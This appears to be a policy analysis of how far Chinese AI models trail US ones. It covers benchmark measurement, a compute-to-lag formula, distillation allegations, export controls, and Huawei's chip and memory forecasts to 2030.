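One likely reason is that developers can prepare for public tests. A company can build many practice tasks that closely resemble a test and use them in reinforcement learning, which raises the model's score more than its general ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that this is easy. Their combined score put K3 above Fable 5, but their staff preferred Fable for daily work.

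Developers can't practise on private tests as they can on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one public mathematics test, but on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

This doesn't prove that DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests. The mathematics test was too easy to separate the two models, and V4 Pro also did badly on a public cybersecurity test. US developers have the same incentive to tune their models, so tuning makes the lag look shorter only if Chinese developers do more of it or benefit more from it.

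CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. But its estimate depends on how it weights them. It weighted five subjects equally and measured one of them, abstract reasoning, with a single test. V4 Pro scored 46% on that test, and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

The omission of abstract reasoning from the assessment of GLM-5.2 probably explains much of the apparent improvement from eight months to six. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight tests for which CAISI lists both scores. If the two models are about equally capable, GLM-5.2 should have the longer lag because it came out later.

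Leaderboards such as Arena, which ask users to choose between two models' answers, have a different weakness, because users may prefer an answer for its appearance or style. K3 ranked first in Arena's front-end coding category in July, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means people chose K3's answer over Fable 5's about 57% of the time. That is a real advantage in designing web pages, but it is weak evidence that K3 can complete a long research task.

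Lags also depend on when companies release their models. The lag between laboratories, as opposed to released products, can be estimated as follows:

laboratory lag = release lag + time the US company held its model − time the Chinese company held its model

Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Fable. K3 came out about 37 days after Fable and scored slightly lower on Artificial Analysis's index. If Moonshot released K3 as soon as it was ready, the laboratory lag was at least 151 days, or about five months. One participant in a forum discussion from the spring, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, similarly argued that counting Mythos increased the lag from under two months to about six.

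But such delays aren't new. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Unreleased models make the true lag longer than the published lag, but they don't explain why the published lag has shrunk since 2023.

Measuring China's lag by comparing open with closed models adds a smaller error. The comparison leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen3-Max, though Qwen3-Max scored only 0.02 ECI points more than Alibaba's best open model. The open models can also include US ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in July 2024, when Chinese models were further back. By December 2026, China led among open models but was still behind overall. The best US open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro.

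### Forecasts of the lag

In May 2025, RAND expected Chinese models to match US ones that year. Epoch AI and CAISI both found that they didn't. At the end of 2025, a US model released in April still scored at least as high on the ECI as any Chinese model. RAND's forecast looks better on narrower measures, since the Chinese model K3 led Arena's front-end coding ranking about seven months after the end of 2025.

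In July 2025, CNAS expected the capability gap to widen, and it did over the rest of that year. On 25 July, Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored about 2 ECI points below xAI's Grok 4. DeepSeek's best model before then was almost 6 points behind Grok 4. By December, the best US model led Qwen3-Max by almost 9 points. The gap then stopped growing. The gap between open and closed models averaged 8 points from January 2026 and was 5 points on 1 September. The autumn releases widened it again, at least until K3.1 Pro.

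The AI Futures Project expected a lag of three to six months. Epoch AI's four-month average and the rough five-month average between K3 and K3.1 Pro are within that range, but CAISI's eight months for V4 Pro is longer. The forecast lag could also be too short if it is meant to cover models that US companies haven't released.

| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, May 2025: Chinese models match US ones in 2025 | More than 8 months behind on the ECI at the end of 2025 | Wrong |
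| CNAS, July 2025: capability gap widens | Wider by the end of 2025; no lasting increase since | Right at first, doubtful for 2026 |
| AI Futures Project: lag of 3 to 6 months | About 4 to 5 months on general indexes; 6 to 8 in CAISI's tests | Roughly right |

Kevin Xu's forecast that the US–China AI gap would widen in 2026 was right about the largest clusters, but the evidence on capability doesn't support it.

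### The lag and the compute gap

During 2026, the compute ratio between the largest known US and Chinese sites roughly tripled, and China's share of owned compute probably fell. If capability closely followed either measure, Chinese models should have fallen noticeably further behind.

Most series that use one method throughout show a steady or shrinking lag. Raschka's release-day figures for the leading Chinese models fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of 4–7 months for GLM-5.2, down from 6–10 months for earlier open models. According to Mozilla's analysis, the task length that open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

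Cloutier and colleagues found a faster decline over a longer period. They divide recent AI history into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. This took 8.5 months for reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, and about 5 to 6 months for the agents that followed in late 2025. They conclude that the time halves with each era. But three eras are very few data points, and the open model that caught up in the first era came from Meta, not a Chinese company. US companies had also released better models by the time open models caught up in each era.

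Other results suggest that the gap has changed little or grown slightly. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap between open and closed models rose from three months to four. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was 6–7 months behind on Epoch's cybersecurity index, which is no better than AISI's estimate for the previous GLM model.

It is therefore fairly certain that the lag didn't grow in proportion to the compute gap. It is much less certain whether the lag shrank, because the clearest declines come from release-day figures and tests developers may have prepared for. CAISI's private tests would be the best check, but CAISI changed its mix of subjects between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and has published only cybersecurity results for K3.

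The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. At the rate of 14 ECI points a year that Epoch AI measured from September 2024, a four-month lag equals about 5 points. At the rate of 20 points that the frontier gained in the year to November 2026, it equals almost 7.

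## How does a compute gap affect model capability?

A tenfold gap in compute is consistent with a capability lag of only several months. In a simple model of AI progress, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be roughly 6 to 13 months behind, and most measurements put Chinese models 4 to 8 months behind. Efficient designs, distillation and the other usual explanations may therefore account for only a few months' difference between the predicted and measured lags.

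### A simple model of the lag

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Algorithms or data that halve this requirement have the same effect as doubling the number of chips. A developer's effective compute is its hardware multiplied by its software efficiency.

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows g-fold a year, and a follower with equally good algorithms has G times less hardware. The follower has as much effective compute today as the leader had L years ago, where g^L = G. Taking logarithms gives:

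lag in years = ln G ÷ ln g

If hardware grows 5-fold a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows by a factor of g = 15 a year. A tenfold compute gap then gives a lag of ln 10 ÷ ln 15 = 2.30 ÷ 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about ten months.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* uses an older estimate of 4.6-fold annual growth for hardware and 3-fold for algorithms. More recent estimates of hardware growth are lower. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at 4-fold a year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI, though each dollar also buys more compute over time.

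Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives 3.5-fold a year from METR's data on task length, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6-fold. Epoch AI's best guess is 10-fold, including post-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the US research institute MIRI, estimates about 20-fold for developers repeating what someone else has already achieved.

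| Hardware growth a year | Algorithmic progress a year | Source of the inputs | Lag with a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 3.5-fold | World's stock of compute; *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 12.5 months |
| 4.6-fold | 3-fold | CSIS | 10.5 months |
| 4-fold | 6-fold | Anthropic's spending; *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 8.7 months |
| 4-fold | 10-fold | Anthropic's spending; Epoch AI's best guess | 7.5 months |
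| 4-fold | 20-fold | Anthropic's spending; MIRI | 6.3 months |

MIRI's figure is probably too high for this purpose. A commenter on the article's LessWrong version objected that the figure depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Almost any later model looks efficient beside them. Epoch AI's guess is also very uncertain, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold, which gives a lag of 13 months at 2-fold and 5 months at 50-fold.

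The lag grows more slowly than the compute gap. Pilz and Khan's range for the compute ratio between leading US and Chinese developers is 6 to 18. If g is 40, the lag is 6 months at the low end of that range and 9 months at the high end.

For the same reason, a widening gap has only a small effect on the lag. China's share of owned compute fell by almost half between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, which under the formula would add two or three months to the lag. The measured lag ranged from 4 to 14 months between 2023 and 2025, so an increase this small would be hard to detect even if compute mattered as much as the formula assumes.

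If g is 15, the formula implies that a four-month lag corresponds to an effective gap of 2.5 to 1, so something must account for the factor of four between that and a tenfold gap. If g is 40, a tenfold gap would by itself produce a lag of about eight months, so a lag of that length needs no further explanation.

### What the formula assumes

- **Equal algorithms.** If a follower adopts each improvement six months late, and algorithms improve 10-fold a year, its lag grows by almost four months.
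- **Equal use of compute.** Both sides must devote the same share of their chips to training and research.
- **Steady growth.** The formula measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's level. A follower whose compute grows more slowly will take longer than that to reach the leader's current level. In July 2026, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind but projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 11 months after its April release.
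- **Prompt release.** Both sides must release models as soon as they finish them, and test scores must reflect the models' real ability.
- **Equal gains at every scale.** A new algorithm must save the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one.

The last assumption may be badly wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study of pre-training, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The study attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more in larger runs.

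A follower would then have less hardware and also get less out of each algorithm. The study estimates that compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency 2.1-fold. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of the hardware would get about 2.9 times less benefit from algorithms, so a tenfold hardware gap would become a 29-fold gap overall. The lag would be about 19 months, compared with 13 if efficiency gains were the same at every scale.

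Chinese models trail by much less than 19 months, so either something else is helping them a great deal or the result doesn't apply to today's models. The second is quite possible. The experiments didn't test improvements in data or post-training, and they stopped at 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23.

### More efficient architectures

Chinese developers have found ways to reduce the computation their models need, especially in attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) describes how DeepSeek reduced this computation with a method called sparse attention, which Z.ai then adopted, and how Moonshot developed another method for very long texts.

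*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an analyst who said that Chinese methods had made attention about ten times simpler. The reduction for a whole model is smaller, because attention is only part of the computation. If attention takes 20% of a model's arithmetic, cutting that part to a tenth reduces the total by only 18%.

These improvements are real. CSIS reports that Western researchers replicated DeepSeek's methods, although US companies had already discovered some of them and kept them secret. But an improvement that everyone can copy doesn't change the ratio between the two sides. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) quotes an OpenAI research lead who credited GRPO, a DeepSeek reinforcement learning method that needs less compute, with speeding up research at most US laboratories.

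According to scaling01, K3 still reasons less efficiently than US models. Architecture therefore better explains how Chinese developers kept up with a fast-moving field than why their lag would be shorter than the formula predicts.

### Published research

A developer that is behind can run fewer experiments by learning what worked for the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. DeepSeek similarly released R1 within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

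Chinese developers also learn from one another. *DeepSeek's V4 makes Chinese AI labs look like one mega-lab*, a newsletter essay, argues that open releases work as shared research because DeepSeek improves the basic architecture, and other companies study it and spend their own compute on coding, agents or products. If the top five Chinese developers never repeated one another's experiments, they could in principle do as much research as one developer with their combined compute. The gap with an average leading US developer would then be about 2 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. In practice, companies share far less than this because they often keep their data and full training methods private.

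China's lag on general indexes was within the three to six months that the AI Futures Project forecast, even though the forecast's main premise, that China would pool its chips in a single project, was wrong. At the scenario's 2 to 1 compute ratio between the leading US developer and that project, the formula gives a lag of two or three months. Shared research may have partly replaced the expected centralisation.

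However, US and Chinese developers copy from each other. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes US developers who build products on Chinese open models. Copying also takes time, since even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it. Epoch AI adds that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy the results.

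### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. These answers serve as worked examples, so the weaker model needs less trial and error to learn the same skill. Unlike a published algorithm, distillation helps developers that are behind far more than it helps the leader.

US companies and agencies allege that Chinese developers have distilled US models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A later campaign, which Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba, brings the total to at least 44.8 million, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a US think tank. SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified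 these counts.

Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from US models since 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Osmonbekov.

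Even a small number of tokens from another model can matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, only 0.3% of the number DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. But about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to other models. After this training, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 73% on a mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1.

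Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A threefold saving would shorten the lag by four or five months, reducing the ten months in the first example to about five. This makes distillation the strongest single explanation for a lag shorter than the formula gives.

Distillation still can't explain everything. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 29% on the same competition, so a developer still needs a capable model to begin with. The developer also needs to do its own reinforcement learning for the model to handle many kinds of task. Chan thinks distillation can improve models only to a limited extent. *America First*, a newsletter essay, reaches a similar conclusion about K3 but finds the contributions of different factors hard to separate.

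The timing also fits poorly with the agencies' strongest claim. SCSP's chart shows the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November 2025. The largest distillation campaign Anthropic described took place between April and June 2026, long after the sharpest narrowing. Earlier distillation may have gone undetected, but SCSP itself says the narrowing doesn't prove what caused it.

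Z.ai's recent delay in releasing GLM-5.5 provides more direct evidence. The company missed its planned November 2026 release date partly because US companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the source is right, Z.ai depended on US models enough for the blocking to disrupt its schedule.

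### Offshore training and compute for users

Renting chips abroad gives Chinese developers more compute, but if the compute gap already includes those chips, renting doesn't explain a lag shorter than the formula gives. Using Pilz and Khan's 8 to 1 ratio for accessed compute in the formula, instead of their 11 to 1 ratio for installed compute, shortens the lag by only about a month.

The effect on individual companies could be larger. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times. The longer wait would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model came as close to the US leaders as before. Other Chinese developers' releases could fill part of the gap.

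US companies also use much of their compute to serve customers, but this reduces their relative advantage in research compute only if they use a larger share for customers than Chinese companies do. Suppose a US company has 100 units of compute and a Chinese company has 10. If both use 60% for customers, they have 40 and 4 units left for research, and the ratio is still 10 to 1. If the Chinese company has to use 80% while the US company still uses 60%, the Chinese company has 2 units left and the ratio doubles to 20 to 1.

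The second case may be more realistic. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that daily demand already took up the vast majority of its compute (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). Serving users is therefore a weak explanation for the short lag, at least for Alibaba.

### RAND's argument about total compute

RAND considers the best model's score a poor measure of a compute gap's effects. It compares AI chips with factory equipment. A company with one production line can make an excellent product, but it can't make as many units, spread its fixed costs as widely or try as many new designs as a company with ten. Likewise, a country with less compute can train one strong model and still support fewer leading developers, experiments and users.

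RAND extends this to the whole economy by treating AI systems as virtual employees. If each one needs the same amount of compute, a country with ten times as much compute can run ten times as many of them, including for AI research. The advantage compounds as these systems raise productivity and help develop better ones.

The evidence on research compute fits this argument. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's advantage over MiniMax was more than twice as large in research compute as in final training runs.

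RAND's claim about the number of leading developers looks weaker. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai have all produced models close to the best in China, and several other companies train their own large models. A shortage of compute hasn't yet reduced the field to one or two developers, though Liang expects most competitors to drop out.

RAND also underestimated how widely other people would run Chinese models. In July 2026, Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). All five were open-weight, so users could run them on their own chips. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a US company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March.

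OpenRouter isn't representative, since most Claude users, for example, don't access the model through it. These figures are also weak evidence about China's own economy, which still needs chips that Chinese users can access. A company that gives away its model may gain influence abroad while another company earns the money from running it.

The number of virtual employees also depends on how much compute each one needs. If a Chinese model did the same work with half the compute, a 10 to 1 US advantage in chips would become a 5 to 1 advantage in completed work. Osmonbekov quotes the co-founder of an AI measurement company who found that Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of US models. But a lower cost doesn't necessarily mean less compute, and the remaining 25% may include the most valuable tasks.

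### Signs of a shortage in China

Chinese executives often describe compute as their main disadvantage. Lin said that US laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much as Chinese ones and were putting much of it into next-generation research. Liang apparently told DeepSeek's investors the same about the gap with the United States. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said Chinese researchers were good at getting the most from a few GPUs but lacked the appetite for risk needed to invent something new. He was still fairly optimistic that the world's leading AI company could be Chinese in three to five years.

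Tang Jie of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, warned at the same event that the gap might be widening. He cited US companies' many unreleased models, so his remark is evidence about hidden capability more than about a chip shortage.

All of these speakers may have had reasons to stress scarcity. Liang was raising money, and Alibaba was trying to buy Nvidia chips that needed approval from both Washington and Beijing. A shortage also makes a company's results look more impressive and its failures easier to excuse. The companies' actions are therefore better evidence than their executives' statements.

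Several companies raised prices before DeepSeek released V4. According to the mega-lab essay, some did so to reduce demand they couldn't meet. This is fairly strong evidence of a chip shortage, since a company with spare chips would normally want those customers. But DeepSeek then offered a 75% discount on V4-Pro, which suggests the shortage wasn't equally severe at every company. V4 also needs less computation for long texts, so DeepSeek could serve more people with the same chips.

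Delays are harder to interpret. The essay cites people in Chinese AI circles who said DeepSeek had held V4 back by almost three months to make it run well on Huawei chips. Either limited access to Nvidia chips or a political preference for Chinese hardware would explain that decision.

Z.ai's GLM-5.5 would have about 3 trillion parameters. Distillation safeguards are one cause of its delay, and the November 2026 chip rule could push its release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three or four times larger. The smaller release could reflect a shortage of compute, a more efficient design, or both.

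### Did scarcity help?

Hugging Face argues that limited compute probably encouraged many of China's efficient designs, and that openness then spread them between companies. Burke, the analyst Osmonbekov quotes on attention, says more directly that Chinese developers found more efficient methods because they couldn't solve the problem by adding chips, as US developers initially did.

This is plausible for particular methods. A company with a small training run also loses less if a risky design fails, as Epoch AI points out, so it can try bolder experiments. Hardware restrictions can't prevent gains from algorithmic improvements that don't depend on scale. In tests on small models, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* found that such improvements produced gains equivalent to as much as 3.5 times more compute.

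But Hugging Face offers only a correlation. US companies can test more ideas, check whether they work at scale and pay researchers more. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It expects companies with more compute to innovate at least as fast as competitors with less.

Individual companies in each country provide better evidence that compute is a weaker constraint than many forecasters assumed. ByteDance's Seed team has about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, but Alibaba and Moonshot have produced China's highest-scoring models. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, yet in July 2026 scaling01 found it behind Chinese developers on Artificial Analysis's index. Google's Gemini 4 models reversed this within months. A developer with far more compute than its rivals can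 therefore have only slightly better models, or even worse ones, at least for a while.

These cases show that compute alone isn't sufficient for a leading model. Every company in the comparison had enough chips to train a competitive model, so the cases don't show that compute is unnecessary.

### The missing counterfactual

If China had faced no export controls since 2022, its developers would almost certainly have had more compute, but how much more depends on what they would have spent. Chan notes that the four largest US hyperscalers planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, far more than Chinese companies could afford. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies might have bought far fewer than US ones.

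The formula gives a rough range for the effect of the controls. If their only effect was the 60% price premium that the AI Futures Project estimated, removing them would have given Chinese companies 1.6 times as much compute and shortened their lag by about two months. If the controls caused the entire tenfold gap, removing them would have shortened the lag by 7 to 10 months. The true effect is probably between these figures, unless scarcity made Chinese companies efficient enough to offset part of the loss.

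In 2024, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, sketched a deliberately pessimistic case in which the controls hurt China but removing them would make little overall difference. This is close to the two-month case, although the reasons for China's weakness could be quite different.

The controls also changed too many things at once for a simple before-and-after comparison. DeepSeek's early success partly reflects the weakness of the October 2022 rule. Later rules pushed companies towards Huawei chips, which slowed some of them in the short term but may help China's chip industry in the long term, as Chan argues.

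Distillation further complicates this because it links China's progress to US progress. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the abilities that Chinese companies could develop with their own compute, talent and data from those that depend on US models or smuggled chips. If much of the progress depends on US models or smuggled chips, a short lag shows how quickly Chinese companies can follow, but not how quickly they could advance alone.

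The November 2026 rule threatens to remove offshore compute suddenly, but its effect on model capability would be hard to isolate because US companies were tightening their safeguards against distillation at the same time. If Moonshot and Z.ai both slow down in 2027, either change could be the cause. Comparing developers that relied heavily on rented chips with those that mostly used chips inside China would be more informative, because the safeguards affect both groups while the rule mainly affects the first.

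## What do forecasts for 2027 to 2030 depend on?

Forecasts for the rest of the decade depend mainly on whether Chinese companies can still get foreign chips and foreign memory. Without them, China's own AI chip production would be tiny next to Nvidia's until at least 2028.

In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Huawei's chip plans with Nvidia's. The same month, Li reported Wu Hequan's forecast that China would hold 30% of the world's computing capacity by 2030. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios for the gap between US and Chinese models.

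| Forecast | What it measures | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: Huawei makes under 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1% in 2028 | Compute made in a year | Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by 2028 |
| Epoch AI: Huawei stays about four years behind Nvidia to 2030 | Chip performance and total output | China can't get the most advanced chipmaking machines |
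| Wu: China has 30% by 2030 | Apparently all computing | None published |
| Anthropic, scenario one: US models lead by 12–24 months in 2028 | Capability | The US tightens chip controls and disrupts distillation |
| Anthropic, scenario two: Chinese models are a few months behind in 2028 | Capability | The US leaves the controls as they were or loosens them |

### How Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia

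Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips each company makes by their average performance.

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million | About 26 times |

At the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei, the company makes only 6% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. To catch up, it would need better chips, more chips or both.

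One way to improve a chip is to fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, into each square millimetre. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million, and Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold difference to last until 2030, because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. SMIC's next process fits only about 20% more transistors into the same area.

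Huawei can also put more silicon into each package. Its original plan was to double performance in each of two generations, a fourfold gain by late 2028. Since denser transistors would supply a factor of only 1.2, the other 3.3 had to come mostly from larger dies or more of them. But larger dies are more likely to contain a defect:

share of working dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

If 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² AI dies would work at the same defect rate. TSMC is enlarging Nvidia's packages, so Huawei has to risk such low yields just to keep pace.

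The third method is to stack dies vertically, which Huawei calls LogicFolding. Stacking two untested dies squares the yield, so about half of the stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1% of the stacks of large dies would. Testing the dies first would avoid much of this loss, but Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mostly on machines that bond whole wafers. Huawei plans to start with phones and wait until 2030 to use the technique in its AI chips. Nvidia will reportedly stack denser dies in 2028, which would raise its density advantage from twofold to almost fourfold.

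In a separate comparison, McGuire expected the performance gap between the best US and Huawei chips to grow from about 5-fold to 17-fold by 2027, close to Epoch AI's figure of 17.5-fold for that year. Both comparisons relied on the companies' published plans, so they could be wrong in the same way.

Huawei has since announced a faster schedule, which aims for a sevenfold gain over two generations, partly by designing its chips for less precise arithmetic. Somala and Bye (2026) take this schedule into account in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of the Epoch AI study, and still expect Huawei to be about four years behind Nvidia in 2030. A gain at 4-bit precision would also add less to an H100e total, because Epoch AI calculates that total at 8 bits.

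### The memory limit

The number of chips Huawei can make depends mostly on memory. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest need HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile should run out in 2026.

For later years, Epoch AI starts with the number of silicon wafers that the Chinese memory company CXMT will use for HBM. SemiAnalysis expects this to rise from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of the resulting memory will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip companies compete for it. It also allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip.

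| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Huawei would make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, compared with almost 100 million for Nvidia. Its share would be about 1% by computing power but 3.2% by memory bandwidth, so its chips would be more useful for serving users than you would expect from their computing power alone.

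The figure of almost 4% for 2026 includes chips with foreign or slower memory, which the 1% for 2028 leaves out, so the drop doesn't mean that Epoch AI expects Chinese production to shrink. If only chips with Chinese HBM are counted in both years, Huawei's share roughly doubles, from 0.5% to 1%.

The 1% figure for China's share of Nvidia's output leaves out other chipmakers, smuggled chips and offshore rental, so it doesn't measure China's share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's forecast is best read as an estimate of the compute China would have if it lost all its foreign sources.

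### What a 30% share would require

Wu's 30% figure could be consistent with Epoch AI's forecast, because it apparently covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips. For China's share to rise from 21% in September 2026 to 30% at the end of 2030, its total computing capacity would have to grow about 9% faster than the world's each year. That is possible if official statistics keep giving ordinary servers a lot of weight.

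A 30% share of the world's AI compute in 2030 is much less likely. If China has about 7% of the installed stock at the end of 2026, as Pilz and Khan's ratio implies, its share would have to grow by 44% every year. If the world's stock only doubled each year from 52 million H100e, which is slower than its recent growth, it would reach about 830 million in 2030, and China would need 250 million.

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, China makes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, and Huawei makes 12–18 million H100e in 2030. To have 250 million H100e, China would therefore have to get most of them from abroad.

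Li also cites a forecast by China Telecom's research institute that Chinese token use will grow from 100 quadrillion in 2026 to more than 35 quintillion in 2030. The article describes this as nearly tenfold growth a year, but a 350-fold increase over four years is about 4.3-fold a year. Either rate would create plenty of demand for chips, but the forecast doesn't show that China can get them.

### Anthropic's scenarios

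Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate, since it competes with Chinese developers and accuses several of them of copying its models. In its paper, it asks the US government for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American AI exports. Anthropic uses the two scenarios to illustrate what it thinks these policies would achieve, and it gives no probability for either.

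The paper cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under stronger restrictions. By the simple formula for the capability lag, that gap gives a US lead of about 8 to 13 months, depending on how fast effective compute grows, which reaches only the bottom of Anthropic's range. For a 24-month lead, the United States would need at least 80 times as much compute.

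Anthropic expects a compute lead to grow into a lead in algorithms, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and use their own models to speed up research. The formula leaves out this effect because it assumes equal algorithms. The effect is plausible, but there was little sign of it in 2026, when the lag stayed at roughly 4 to 8 months while the compute gap widened. A lead of 8 to 12 months, which neither scenario describes, seems at least as likely as one of 24 months.

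### Five variables that separate the forecasts

Forecasts for 2027 to 2030 depend partly on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) China produces. More memory would narrow the gap, but slowly. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling ten times as much HBM as Huawei's entire Chinese supply would raise Huawei's 2028 output from 1% to 11% of Nvidia's. It considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. Chinese production may also be starting late. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM from an unnamed source.

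**US licensing.** Legal sales of US chips to China could change the ratio much faster. The 3 million H200s that McGuire modelled for one year would provide three times as much compute as Huawei's projected output for 2028. In IFP's scenarios for 2026, sales of a Blackwell chip cut the US advantage in newly acquired compute from about 12:1 to 4:1 or less. But US policy was moving toward tighter limits in December 2026, when Nanos and colleagues expected Congress to add further restrictions. China would also have to allow the imports, which it mostly didn't in 2026.

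**Offshore rental.** If China lost access to all the chips it rents abroad, the US compute advantage would rise from 8:1 to 11:1, by Pilz and Khan's estimates for the end of 2026. The effect could be larger in later years. By 2029, the overseas leases that Everlyn and colleagues expect could power B300s equivalent to about 3.6 million H100s, or more with newer chips. However, they made this forecast two months before the November 2026 rule on remote access.

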